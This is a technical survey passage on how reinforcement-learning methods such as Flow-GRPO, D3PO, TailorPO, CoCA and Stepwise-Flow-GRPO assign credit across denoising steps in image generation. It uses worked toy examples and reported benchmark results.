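In image generation, the trainer has one score for each finished picture and no human judgments of the intermediate steps. The trainer must turn that score into credit for ten to fifty denoising steps. The rules that need the least compute use a single completed run. They do not account for other outcomes that were possible from the same intermediate state, so luck in the later steps affects the credit given to earlier ones.

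### Equal credit in Flow-GRPO

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought equal credit to flow matching by adding fresh noise to its deterministic steps, so that each step involves a choice to credit. For a step of length $h$ toward the clean image, their sampler computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\right] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta.$$

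Here $\epsilon$ is a standard Gaussian draw, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and $\hat{x}_1$ is the model's estimate of the noise still in the image. That noise contributes a variance of $t^2$ to the state. The term with $\hat{x}_1$ removes a little of it, which lowers the variance by about $h\sigma_t^2$, and the fresh noise adds the same amount back, so the total amount of noise stays right. With 40 steps, the random and deterministic samplers produce pictures that look the same.

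The noise strength follows the schedule $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. With $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much more noise degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

For each prompt, the model generates 24 pictures. Training uses 10 steps per picture instead of the finished model's 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures have drifting colors and blurred details, but this does little harm because GRPO only compares pictures within a group, and all of them are equally rough. However, the reward model scores cruder pictures, from shorter trajectories, than the ones users will see.

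Although the advantage is the same at every step, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, two other parts of the objective act step by step. A step that has reached its clipping limit stops receiving a push while its neighbors continue. The penalty for departing from the original model also has a separate term for each step, which with the schedule above works out as

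$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(t)} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{a}{2}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\,\big\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|^2.$$

The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 0.11 at $t=0.9$ and 9 at $t=0.1$. For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change in the predicted velocity is therefore 81 times as large near the end as near the start. The push that the advantage gives to the velocity is proportional to the square root of that factor, so it is nine times as strong at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. Even when every step gets equal credit, the late steps, which mostly add texture, get a stronger push and a much heavier penalty than the early ones.

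This crude rule works well. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy in rendering written text rose from 59% to 92%. The model also improved on tasks it had not practiced. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

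GenEval accuracy reached 95% with or without the penalty, but the penalty preserved image quality. An automatic measure of quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, which predicts human preferences, removing the penalty did not reduce image quality, but different random seeds then produced nearly identical pictures.

### A wrong color that later steps repair

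Suppose the first step in drawing the cube chooses its color, and it chooses the right one, red, half the time. Pictures that start with red turn out good 90% of the time, compared with 80% of those that start with a wrong color, which later steps can repair. A good picture is rated 1 and a bad one 0, so the average rating is 0.85. Each run's credit is its rating minus that average.

| First color | Ending | Share of runs | Equal credit, every step | Exact credit, color step | Exact credit, later steps together |
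|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 45% | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Right | Bad | 5% | −0.85 | +0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | Repaired | 40% | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | Not repaired | 10% | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.80 |

In the third row, equal credit rewards the color step's mistake with +0.15, the same credit it would get for picking red, and gives the repair steps less than they contributed. This is the usual objection to equal credit, and it is valid for that single run.

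Over many runs the complaint loses its force. The mistake gets +0.15 in 80% of cases and −0.85 in 20%, and

$$0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times (-0.85) = -0.05,$$

which is exactly its advantage: the wrong color lowers the expected rating from 0.85 to 0.80. The later steps also get the right push on average. Their equal credit differs from their exact credit by the 0.05 that belongs to the color, and by then the color is already settled. In a policy gradient, adding a number to a step's credit makes no difference on average if that number does not depend on what the step chose.

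However, the credit is noisy. On the mistaken runs it has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so it takes 64 of these runs to shrink the standard error to the size of the effect, and 256 to shrink it to half that size. In about one in six groups of 24 pictures, with 12 of each color, the mistaken runs will score better than the correct ones, and training on those groups will push the model toward the wrong color.

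If the repair instead succeeds 90% of the time, both colors lead to a good picture equally often. The average rating is then 0.90, and the mistake's average credit is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0$. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because its exact advantage is also zero. If the repair succeeded 95% of the time, perhaps because repainting the cube also cleans up its edges, training would favor the mistake.

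So the complaints fall into two groups. That one run's credit rewards a blunder, or blames a good composition for a botched finish, is a complaint about noise, and more samples or better estimates will reduce it. That training tolerates a blunder which later steps reliably repair is a complaint about the target. It applies equally to perfect credit, because the rater never sees the blunder. Equal credit rewards helpful steps, on average and inefficiently, and it is blind to whether a step was acceptable. (Clipping and the division by the group's standard deviation shift the target slightly, but neither has anything to do with how the model behaved on the way.)

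### One preference for two whole trajectories

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, describe how D3PO, a form of direct preference optimization for diffusion models, applies a final preference to every step. The model generates two trajectories for the same prompt. The one with the better final picture becomes the winner $w$ and the other the loser $l$, at every step. The loss at step $t$ is

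$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}\right).$$

This gives the steps nearly equal credit. All the winner's steps become more likely and all the loser's steps less likely, but the adjustment is smaller at steps where the model already separates the two.

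Diffusion-DPO spreads the preference differently, because it starts from recorded pairs of finished pictures and has no trajectories. It makes its own intermediate states by adding noise to the two pictures. At a randomly chosen noise level, it trains the model to improve on the original model's noise prediction more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. The training therefore favors steps that agree with a preferred finished picture, called finished-looking steps here. It cannot reward or punish anything the model did while making either picture. If a model first painted the cube green and then repaired it, the noisy versions would all come from the finished red cube, so the green stage would not affect the training.

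Ren and colleagues raise two objections to D3PO. The first is that the better final picture may have come from the worse intermediate state. They define the quality of an intermediate state as its value and argue that one final picture is not enough to determine it. They also show pairs in which the intermediate states rank in the opposite order to the final pictures.

The color example shows how often this might happen. Suppose one run began with red, another began with green, and exactly one of them ended well. The red run wins with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ and the green run with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, so D3PO labels the wrong color as the better first step in 31% of these pairs. Most of the labels are still right, so this objection is again mainly about noise. With a repair rate of 90%, the labels would split evenly, and no number of pairs would show that red is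 the better first step.

Their second objection concerns the direction of the gradient. Each step is a random draw around a predicted mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$. If the winner's and the loser's states respond similarly to changes in the network, the update is proportional to

$$\left(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l\right) + \left(\mu_\theta(x_t^l) - \mu_\theta(x_t^w)\right).$$

The first difference points toward the winner and the second toward the loser. Ren and colleagues conclude that the second difference weakens training and may even raise the probability of the pictures people like less.

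This objection is weaker than it looks. If the current model generated both trajectories, then $x_{t-1}^w - \mu_\theta(x_t^w)$ is the random part of the winner's step, $\sigma_t\epsilon^w$, and the whole expression equals $\sigma_t(\epsilon^w - \epsilon^l)$. The second difference cancels the part of the first that the two trajectories inherited from earlier steps, leaving the difference due to this step's own randomness, which is what its credit should depend on. But the two steps started from different states, so the comparison still mixes the quality of the step with everything else that differed between the runs.

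TailorPO removes that difference. At each step, the model draws two candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$. The trainer computes the clean estimate for each, scores both estimates with the reward model, and applies the preference loss to the pair. The better candidate becomes the starting point for the next step. A variant, TailorPO-G, also shifts the better candidate in the direction that raises its reward before training on it. Ren and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 simple prompts about animals. They trained a separate model for each reward, and the table gives each model's score on the reward it was trained on.

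| Reward | Original model | DDPO | D3PO | TailorPO | TailorPO-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.79 | 6.57 | 6.46 | 6.66 | 6.96 |
| ImageReward | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| HPSv2 | 27.51 | 28.00 | 27.80 | 28.37 | 28.03 |
| PickScore | 20.20 | 20.24 | 20.40 | 20.34 | 20.68 |
| JPEG compressibility | −105.5 | −37.4 | −29.3 | −6.7 | not tested |

The paper's text says TailorPO and TailorPO-G beat the other methods on every reward, but TailorPO trails D3PO on PickScore. The largest gain, in compressibility, is the least desirable because that reward favors small files, and every method tested, including TailorPO, learned to produce pictures with blank backgrounds. However, ten people who compared 225 pairs of pictures for each pair of methods favored TailorPO and TailorPO-G over the alternatives.

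A further experiment separates the effects of the two repairs. D3PO, which ranks the intermediate states by the final picture, had an aesthetic score of 6.46 and an ImageReward of 0.95. Ranking them by their clean estimates instead, without a shared starting point, gave 6.40 and 0.98. Adding the shared starting point raised the scores to 6.69 and 1.16. The D3PO scores are averages over three runs, while the others come from a single random seed, so small gaps between them mean little. But nearly all the improvement over D3PO seems to come from comparing two steps that began in the same place, rather than from correcting the order of the labels.

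One reason may be that the new labels also contain errors. Ren and colleagues measured these by generating 100 pictures from each of 100 intermediate states and comparing their average score with the score of the clean estimate. Steps are numbered from 20 down to the finished picture. With the aesthetic score, the estimate was off by about 5% at step 12 and by 0.5% at the last step. After long training, the error at step 12 grew to 13%. For compressibility, it was 23% at step 12 even before training. Ren and colleagues reply that only the order of the two candidates matters, which is true, but two candidates from the same state may differ by less than the error. They also trained on steps 20 and 16, where the picture is noisiest, but did not report the error at those steps. Like equal credit, TailorPO aims at helpful steps, but its labels are subject to bias in a forecast instead of chance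 in a single ending.

### Fixed shares for early and late steps

Early steps decide the layout and late ones the texture, so some methods give them different shares of the credit. Researchers disagree on which should get more. Ren and colleagues describe a 2024 method called Dense Reward View, which gives the initial steps a larger weight in the preference loss than the later ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization*, give later steps more weight. They multiply the picture's advantage by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $t$ counts down from the noisiest step to the last. With 50 steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, for example, the first step would get 8% of the advantage and the last 95%.

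Discounting of this kind is standard in reinforcement learning because an action is less likely to have caused a reward that arrives much later. That reasoning fails in denoising, where the first steps determine whether the image contains a cube at all. Zhang and colleagues' system outperformed GPT-4o at illustrating metaphors, but it also rewrites the prompt in stages and uses a specially designed reward, so its success is not evidence that the discount helps.

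Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, compared several fixed schedules. They weighted each step in proportion to $k^p$, where $k$ is the number of steps remaining, so a larger $p$ favors the early steps more. A mild preference for early steps ($p=0.5$) did slightly better than equal weights, but a strong one ($p=1.5$) did worse.

TempFlow-GRPO also concentrates the reward on the noisy early steps, using a weight that depends on the noise level. This makes sense because in Flow-GRPO the same advantage pushes the predicted velocity nine times harder at $t=0.1$ than at $t=0.9$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *SGA-Flow-GRPO* that TempFlow-GRPO reached 94% on GenEval after 3,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 92% after 4,800. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the weights, because TempFlow-GRPO also branches its trajectories to test individual steps.

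Fixed weights barely change which choices count as good. Doubling the color step's credit changes the mistake's average from −0.05 to −0.10 and leaves an average of zero unchanged. If every step had its own network, any set of positive weights would lead to the same best model. In practice, all the steps share one network, so the weights determine which steps take priority when an improvement to the early steps harms the late ones. Weights can also reduce noise if they favor steps whose choices have a large effect on the score. They can't distinguish a good early step from a bad one, because both get the same weight.

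Equal credit applies across the picture as well as over time, so the sky behind the cube gets the same credit as the cube. Yang and colleagues instead divide the advantage among regions. They calculate how sensitive the reward is to small changes in each part of the finished picture, and give *less* credit where the sensitivity is high, because they found that the most sensitive regions often had nothing to do with the prompt. Their method reached 95% on GenEval after 1,800 training steps.

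In the same comparison, DiffusionNFT reached 94% after only 1,700. Like Diffusion-DPO, it adds noise to finished pictures and trains on the result, without dividing credit among the steps of a trajectory. A trainer who cares only about the final score may thus do best to ignore the intermediate steps.

### Shares based on resemblance to the finished picture

The fixed schedules give every run the same shares. In CoCA, the shares depend on the run. Liao and colleagues measure how closely each intermediate state resembles the finished one, in the compressed space where the model works, and divide the final reward in proportion to the growth in resemblance:

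$$\mathrm{Sim}_t = \frac{\langle x_t, x_0\rangle}{\|x_t\|\,\|x_0\|}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\mathrm{Sim}_{t-1}-\mathrm{Sim}_t}{\mathrm{Sim}_0-\mathrm{Sim}_T}, \qquad r_t = w_t\, r(x_0,c).$$

Because the similarity fluctuates from step to step, the method averages it over windows of five steps. It also normalizes the rewards before and after dividing them among the steps.

The formula has the same form as the exact advantage, but it uses similarity to the final picture instead of value. Value measures how good the picture will probably be, while similarity reaches 1 at the end of every trajectory, however good or bad the picture is. The shares therefore identify the steps that bring the picture closer to its final form, and the final reward determines only whether those steps get credit or blame. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the shares are "not a causal or counterfactual attribution" and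 describe them as a practical way to weight the signal.

Much of the growth in similarity is also automatic. On the straight line of flow matching, if picture and noise have equal size and no correlation, the similarity at time $t$ is

$$\frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}},$$

which is 0.11 at $t=0.9$, 0.71 at $t=0.5$ and 0.99 at $t=0.1$, whatever the picture shows. To that extent the method is a fixed schedule that favors the first half. The part that varies between runs does seem to add something. Liao and colleagues found that the pattern of shares differed considerably from prompt to prompt, and CoCA outperformed all of their fixed schedules.

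It also did well against other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where training used 50 steps per picture. The table gives scores on the training prompts. DDPO gives each step the full reward, the second rule gives each step an equal share, and TDPO trains a critic.

| Reward | Original model | DDPO | Equal fractions | TDPO | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.57 | 7.11 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 7.58 |
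| ImageReward | 0.92 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.69 |
| HPSv2 | 27.37 | 27.95 | 28.22 | 28.30 | 29.08 |
| PickScore | 21.46 | 21.95 | 22.04 | 22.21 | 22.49 |

On average, CoCA learned 25% to 100% faster for the same number of scored pictures. Adding it to DanceGRPO, a relative of Flow-GRPO, helped less. HPSv2 rose from 37.13 to 37.20 when it was the only reward, and from 32.47 to 33.84 when training also rewarded agreement with the prompt. When Liao and colleagues divided the reward according to the scores of clean estimates instead of similarity, the aesthetic score reached only 6.68, which they attribute to the reward model scoring unfinished pictures poorly. Models trained with CoCA settle the layout sooner, but their pictures may be oversaturated and too sharp.

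Liao and colleagues offer a proof that CoCA's rule has the same objective as equal credit, but the proof does not cover CoCA itself. It correctly assumes that the shares add up to the final reward. It also treats each share as a reward that depends only on decisions made up to that step, whereas a CoCA share depends on the finished picture and therefore on every later decision too.

The color example shows what can change. Suppose that the color step gets twice the usual credit if its color survives to the end and half if later steps paint over it. Suppose also that pictures which start red and fail do so for some other reason, so that the red survives. With a repair rate of 90%, where exact credit is zero for both colors, the average credits become

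$$\text{wrong: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)(0.1) - 2(0.1)(0.9) = -0.135, \qquad \text{right: } 2(0.9)(0.1) - 2(0.1)(0.9) = 0.$$

The mistake is visible again. If it is repaired, it earns little praise because the finished picture does not resemble it, and if it is not, it takes a double share of the blame. This preference for the direct route comes from geometric similarity, not from anyone judging the detour to be wrong, though a person watching the process might well approve of it. The preference can also mislead training. If the detour succeeds 95% of the time, the wrong color averages −0.057 and the right one −0.050, so training slightly favors the right color even though it leads to worse pictures.

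Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, use nearly the same measure but give almost no share to any step that moves away from the finished picture. They describe the steps with large shares as "more causally important to the final output". The measure doesn't support a claim that strong. For example, a green cube that later steps turned red did not resemble the result, but it might have caused the finished cube's neat edges.

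On FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, the shares alone raised HPSv2 from 0.299 to 0.310 and ImageReward from 1.10 to 1.26. The complete method, which also adjusts the balance between several rewards for each picture, raised HPSv2 further, to 0.323, but ImageReward only to 1.20. On the video model Wan2.2, the overall score on VBench, a standard test, rose from 81.3 to 82.0, while giving every step equal credit left it at 81.3.

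### A separate timetable for each reward

Trainers often combine separate rewards for qualities such as beauty, legible text and fidelity to the prompt. They usually add these rewards with fixed weights and apply the sum at every step. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overall weights but lets each reward count more at the steps where it is most informative. For example, a detector can count objects once the layout exists, but fine detail is hard to judge until the image is nearly free of noise.

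To find those steps, they take pictures from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, and add noise up to level $t$. The model in training then finishes each noisy picture 16 times, and each reward model scores the results. Let $\bar\mu_{i,t}$ be the average score from reward $i$. In the version used for training, the informativeness of a step is

$$\Delta D_{i,t} = \log\bar\mu_{i,t-1} - \log\bar\mu_{i,t}.$$

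If the average is 0.60 from one noise level and 0.66 from the next cleaner one, the gain is 0.095. A large gain means that much of what this reward depends on is determined at that step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gains for counting objects, for written text and for ImageReward were concentrated in the noisy steps, while those for the other rewards were spread almost evenly across all steps.

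Chen and colleagues then convert the gains into a table of weights $W_{i,t}$ under two constraints. The weights of each reward must add up to the share the user chose for it, and every step must get the same total. Take two rewards with equal shares and only two steps. Let counting have relative gains of 1.5 at the early step and 0.5 at the late one, and let beauty have 1 at both. The resulting weights are

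| | Early step | Late step |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Beauty | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Beauty moves to the late step although its own gains are flat, because counting has taken up most of the early one.

These weights are the same for every run, so ReCAST, like a fixed schedule, does not judge particular steps. It estimates when a helpful step is likely to matter for each reward. Unlike a single schedule, it can change which steps count as helpful. Suppose an early choice raises the expected counting score by 0.10 and lowers the expected beauty score by 0.12. The choice is a small net loss with equal weights, but with the early weights in the table, the gain in counting outweighs the loss in beauty, so training favors the choice.

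Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with constant weights in 15 matched runs, training with four rewards at a time and using five sets of overall weights and three random seeds. When one of the rewards was for legible text, ReCAST scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons and raised the average combined score from 2.867 to 2.920. That gain of 0.053 was barely larger than its standard deviation across seeds, 0.049. When the fourth reward was GenEval, the two methods scored about the same, with 2.878 for ReCAST and 2.881 for constant weights.

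The better evidence comes from four reward models that were not used in training. All four gave ReCAST the higher average in both settings, and each scored it higher in between 9 and 13 of 15 comparisons. A language model that compared pictures from the text-rendering runs preferred ReCAST's 57% of the time. Even with better timing, training on GenEval still lowered the score from HPSv3, one of the four outside models. HPSv3 gave the original model 9.19, the model trained with constant weights 8.02 and the one trained with ReCAST 8.58.

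## Estimating what each step changed

Equal credit and fixed shares need only one finished run, but estimating the exact credit for a step, $V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)$, requires knowing how good a final picture to expect before and after the step. Image researchers have tried three ways to estimate this: scoring the clean estimate at each state, running several continuations from one state and comparing the finished images, and training a reward model to score noisy states directly.

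### A score for every draft

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, the method of Savani and colleagues, scores clean estimates. For each prompt, the model draws one sample of noise, $x_T$, and generates a whole group of pictures from it, each in ten random steps. At every state $x_t$ along the way, it also runs five quick steps without added randomness to reach a clean picture, which serves as a draft. The reward model scores the draft, and generation then continues from $x_t$ as if nothing had happened. If $r_t$ is the score of the draft, the step gain and the sum of the gains are

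$$r_t = R\big(\hat x_0(t), c\big), \qquad g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = r_0 - r_T.$$

If a run's drafts score 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.70, the changes between drafts are +0.12, −0.04 and +0.12. They form a telescoping sum: the scores in between cancel out, so the changes add up to the last score minus the first, or 0.20.

All the runs in a group start from the same noise, so they have the same first draft and the same $r_T$, and the run with the largest total gain also has the best final picture. If each run had its own noise, a run could get a large total gain by starting from a poor first draft. But after the first step the runs are in different states, so comparing their fifth steps no longer compares alternatives from one starting point.

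The gains then replace the final score in GRPO's advantage formula. Savani and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all runs in the group, rather than separately for each step, and call this joint normalization. The example below shows the effect on four invented runs, each with one early and one late step.

| Run | Early gain | Late gain | Joint: early | Joint: late | Separate: early | Separate: late |
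|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | +0.02 | +2.23 | −0.32 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.41 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.01 | −1.41 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| D | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.41 | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With separate normalization, a difference of 0.01 at the late step counts for as much as a difference of 0.20 at the early one, although it may be nothing but noise. Real gains do shrink toward the end of generation, and Savani and colleagues found that separate normalization learned more slowly, though it reached similar rewards in the end. Joint normalization has an oddity of its own. Every late step in the table gets a negative advantage, although none of them lowered the score. On average this does no harm, since the shift is the same whatever the step chose, but it adds noise. (The supplement to the paper prints a version that subtracts each step's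 own mean, which would avoid the problem.)

### Looking good now and ending well

In the color example, 90% of runs that start red end well, compared with 80% of runs that start with a wrong color, which later steps can repair. Suppose a run starts green, later steps repair the color, and the reward model scores each draft as if it were a finished picture.

| | Before the color | After green | Finished | Credit for green | Credit for the repair |
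|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Draft score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

The draft score drops to 0.30 because the draft shows a green cube and the user asked for a red one. The value hardly drops, because the model will probably fix the color. If starting with red raises the draft score to 0.90, the two colors get credits of +0.30 and −0.30 instead of the exact +0.05 and −0.05. The signs are right, but the color step gets six times the correct weight.

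Part of the gap arises because the clean estimate blends several possible pictures or, after a few extra steps, shows only one of them. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) run all the remaining steps deterministically from every state. They argue that the result amounts to an average over all the random endings, because deterministic and random sampling produce the same distribution of states at each noise level.

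That argument is insufficient because it guarantees that the two distributions match only over the whole population of states. Deterministic endings therefore score as well as random ones on average, but the scores for a particular state can differ. If random steps repair a certain green cube 80% of the time, the single deterministic ending either repairs it or does not, so the score is 1 or 0 instead of 0.80.

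Still, a draft made in several steps includes some of the corrections the model would normally make, so it should be closer to the value than a one-step estimate. It is unclear whether this matters in practice. Savani and colleagues write that scores from one to three steps are noisy and degrade training, but in their supplement they report about the same performance with two, five and eight steps.

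### The sum of the gains and the credit for one gain

Savani and colleagues argue that because the gains telescope, maximizing them is equivalent to maximizing the improvement from the initial noise to the final picture. This is true of the sum of the gains, but their update credits each step only with its own gain.

A policy gradient for the total would credit a step with its own gain and all the later ones,

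$$g_t + g_{t-1} + \dots + g_1 = r_0 - r_t.$$

This is the final score minus a number fixed before the step made its choice, so on average it pushes training in the right direction however bad the draft scores are. Using a step's own gain doesn't guarantee this. The next table gives the average credit for each starting color, using the draft scores above and two repair rates.

| Repair rate | Start | Exact credit | Own gain only | Own and later gains |
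|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Green | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| 80% | Red | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 95% | Green | +0.025 | −0.30 | +0.35 |
| 95% | Red | −0.025 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

At a repair rate of 95%, starting green leads to better pictures. The full sum gives green an advantage of 0.05, which is the correct value. The own-gain rule penalizes green as heavily as before, and more samples will not change that. In general, the rule discourages any step that makes the draft worse now so that the picture can be better later.

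Such greedy choice is safe when the reward is monotone, meaning that steps never lower it, and submodular, meaning that a given step adds at least as much if it comes early as if it comes late. In the classic problem of picking a fixed number of items, greedy choice then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended guarantees of this kind to decisions that depend on how earlier ones turned out. Savani and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Kveton and colleagues that applies the idea to policy gradients.

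The color example breaks the condition. Finishing the picture adds 0.70 after a green start and at most 0.10 after a red one, so the bad start (green) increases what later steps can add. Real image rewards may satisfy the condition, but the evidence is thin. Savani and colleagues say they "do not formally verify submodularity" and point instead to gains shrinking during generation. They measured the average absolute size of the gains, which doesn't distinguish rises from falls. Their measurement also compares early steps with late ones, while diminishing returns concern the same step taken in different circumstances. The draft scores they plot for two real runs dip, recover and cross, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that never falls.

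Savani and colleagues came close to testing this directly with a variant in which each step also received a share of later gains, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. (The printed formula adds up the gains of *earlier* steps, presumably a slip in the numbering.) They found no significant improvement when they trained on PickScore. This could be because useful sacrifices are rare in this setting or because the extra noise from the later gains cancels the benefit of counting them, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

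### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an older theory of rewards for progress. An agent that collects a bonus whenever it moves toward a goal may learn to go in circles and collect the bonus forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

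$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Moving away from the goal then costs as much as moving toward it earned. They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, considered reward shaping unsuitable for diffusion models because noisy images are hard to evaluate. Using draft scores $r_t$ as the potential $\Phi$ avoids this problem. Suppose $\Phi(x_t) = r_t$ for every unfinished state, $\Phi = 0$ for the finished picture, and $\gamma = 1$. The last step then earns $r_0 - r_1$, where $r_0$ is the final reward, and every other step earns $r_{t-1} - r_t$. These are the same gains as in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

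The 1999 theorem therefore applies to the gains only if the learner maximizes their sum. If the learner judges each gain separately, which steps count as good depends on the potential. Both kinds of learner agree on which steps are good if the potential equals the true value, because each gain is then the step's exact advantage. The further the potential is from the true value, the more important it is to also credit a step with its share of the later gains.

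A poor potential can misassign credit, as in the portrait of the tired nurse. Suppose that copying the private photograph and composing from scratch both lead to pictures that average 0.80. The draft before the choice scores 0.60. Copying produces an early draft that looks nearly finished and scores 0.70, while composing produces a rough one that scores 0.50. The exact credit is zero for both choices, but their own gains are +0.10 for copying and −0.10 for composing. Training on own gains would therefore reinforce copying, even though raters like the final pictures equally well.

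Ng and colleagues also assumed a fixed potential. Here the model being trained produces the drafts, so every update changes their scores. Within one batch the scores are fixed and the sum still telescopes, so a learner that credited each step with all later gains would be safe. If each step is credited only with its own gain, the standard for a good step shifts as the model changes. This could help, because once a model learns to repair green cubes reliably, its drafts will begin to show the repair, and the penalty for green will shrink toward its proper size. It could also hurt, because long training can make clean estimates less accurate, as tests of TailorPO showed.

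A more serious problem would arise if the trainer passed gradients through the draft scores, because the model could then increase the total gain, $r_0 - r_T$, by making its first draft worse. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO removes this incentive by treating the scores as fixed numbers and comparing only runs with the same first draft.

### Results against Flow-GRPO

Despite these doubts, the method trains faster than equal credit. Savani and colleagues compared it with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in four settings with three reward models. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO earned more reward per training step in all four settings and ended with a higher reward in three. They also took models trained on PickScore and tested them on GenEval, which was not part of the reward. They ran this test with and without guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. Both methods reached 60%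 without guidance. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 71% and Flow-GRPO 68%, up from 63% for the original model. Most of the difference came from counting objects and placing them correctly.

Making a five-step draft at each of ten steps adds 50 network evaluations per picture. Savani and colleagues report that each training iteration took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but in their timings with ImageReward it took 3.8 times as long (29.8 seconds against 7.9). The method still reached a given reward 20% to 40% sooner because it needed a third to half as many iterations.

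Two other results are less dramatic than they look. When the reward was mainly for legible text, Flow-GRPO's training collapsed after about 500 steps, while the stepwise version kept improving. But its developers had trained Flow-GRPO on legible text without such a collapse, so the set-up may be partly to blame. After 400 GPU hours of training on GenEval itself, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 87%. Savani and colleagues compare this with 72% for Flow-GRPO, a figure from the original paper, which reports a final score of 95%. The 72% may be Flow-GRPO's score after a similar amount of computing, in which case the comparison shows only that the stepwise version improves faster at first.

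### Crediting the step that turns a run around

TP-GRPO, the method of Tong and colleagues, is one reply to the problem of delayed effects. Each step normally receives its own gain, measured from fully completed drafts. The exception is a turning point, a step at which the scores stop moving against the overall direction of the run and begin to move with it. A turning point receives the whole change from there to the end,

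$$r_t^{\text{agg}} = R(x_0) - R\big(x_t^{\text{ODE}}\big),$$

where $x_t^{\text{ODE}}$ is the deterministic completion of $x_t$. This is the sum of the step's own gain and all later ones. The first step has no predecessor, so it gets the long-term reward whenever its gain points in the same direction as the run as a whole.

Suppose the repair of the green cube takes two steps and the drafts score 0.60, 0.30, 0.40 and 1. The three steps then change the score by −0.30, +0.10 and +0.60. TP-GRPO raises the middle step's reward from 0.10 to 0.70, which seems fair because that step started the recovery, though it gained little by itself. The step that introduced the green keeps its reward of −0.30.

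TP-GRPO's long-term term gives more credit to steps that rescue a run, but none to useful sacrifices. A useful sacrifice lowers the score in a run that ends higher, so its gain always runs against the overall direction, and by definition it can't be a turning point. In the color example, TP-GRPO even makes the problem worse. The green start still gets −0.30 when the repair succeeds, but it gets −0.60 when the repair fails, because the step then matches the run's decline. At a repair rate of 95%, green averages about −0.32 before normalization, against +0.39 for red, although green leads to better pictures.

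Tong and colleagues retrained Flow-GRPO on their own hardware, along with a version of TempFlow-GRPO that kept only its branching. The table gives each model's score on the task it was trained on and, after the slash, an automatic rating of image quality on other prompts. The TP-GRPO column is for the variant that accepts only turning points whose long-term reward exceeds their own gain.

| Trained on | Flow-GRPO | TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | TP-GRPO |
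|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 96.7% / 3.86 | 97.0% / 3.40 | 97.3% / 3.98 |
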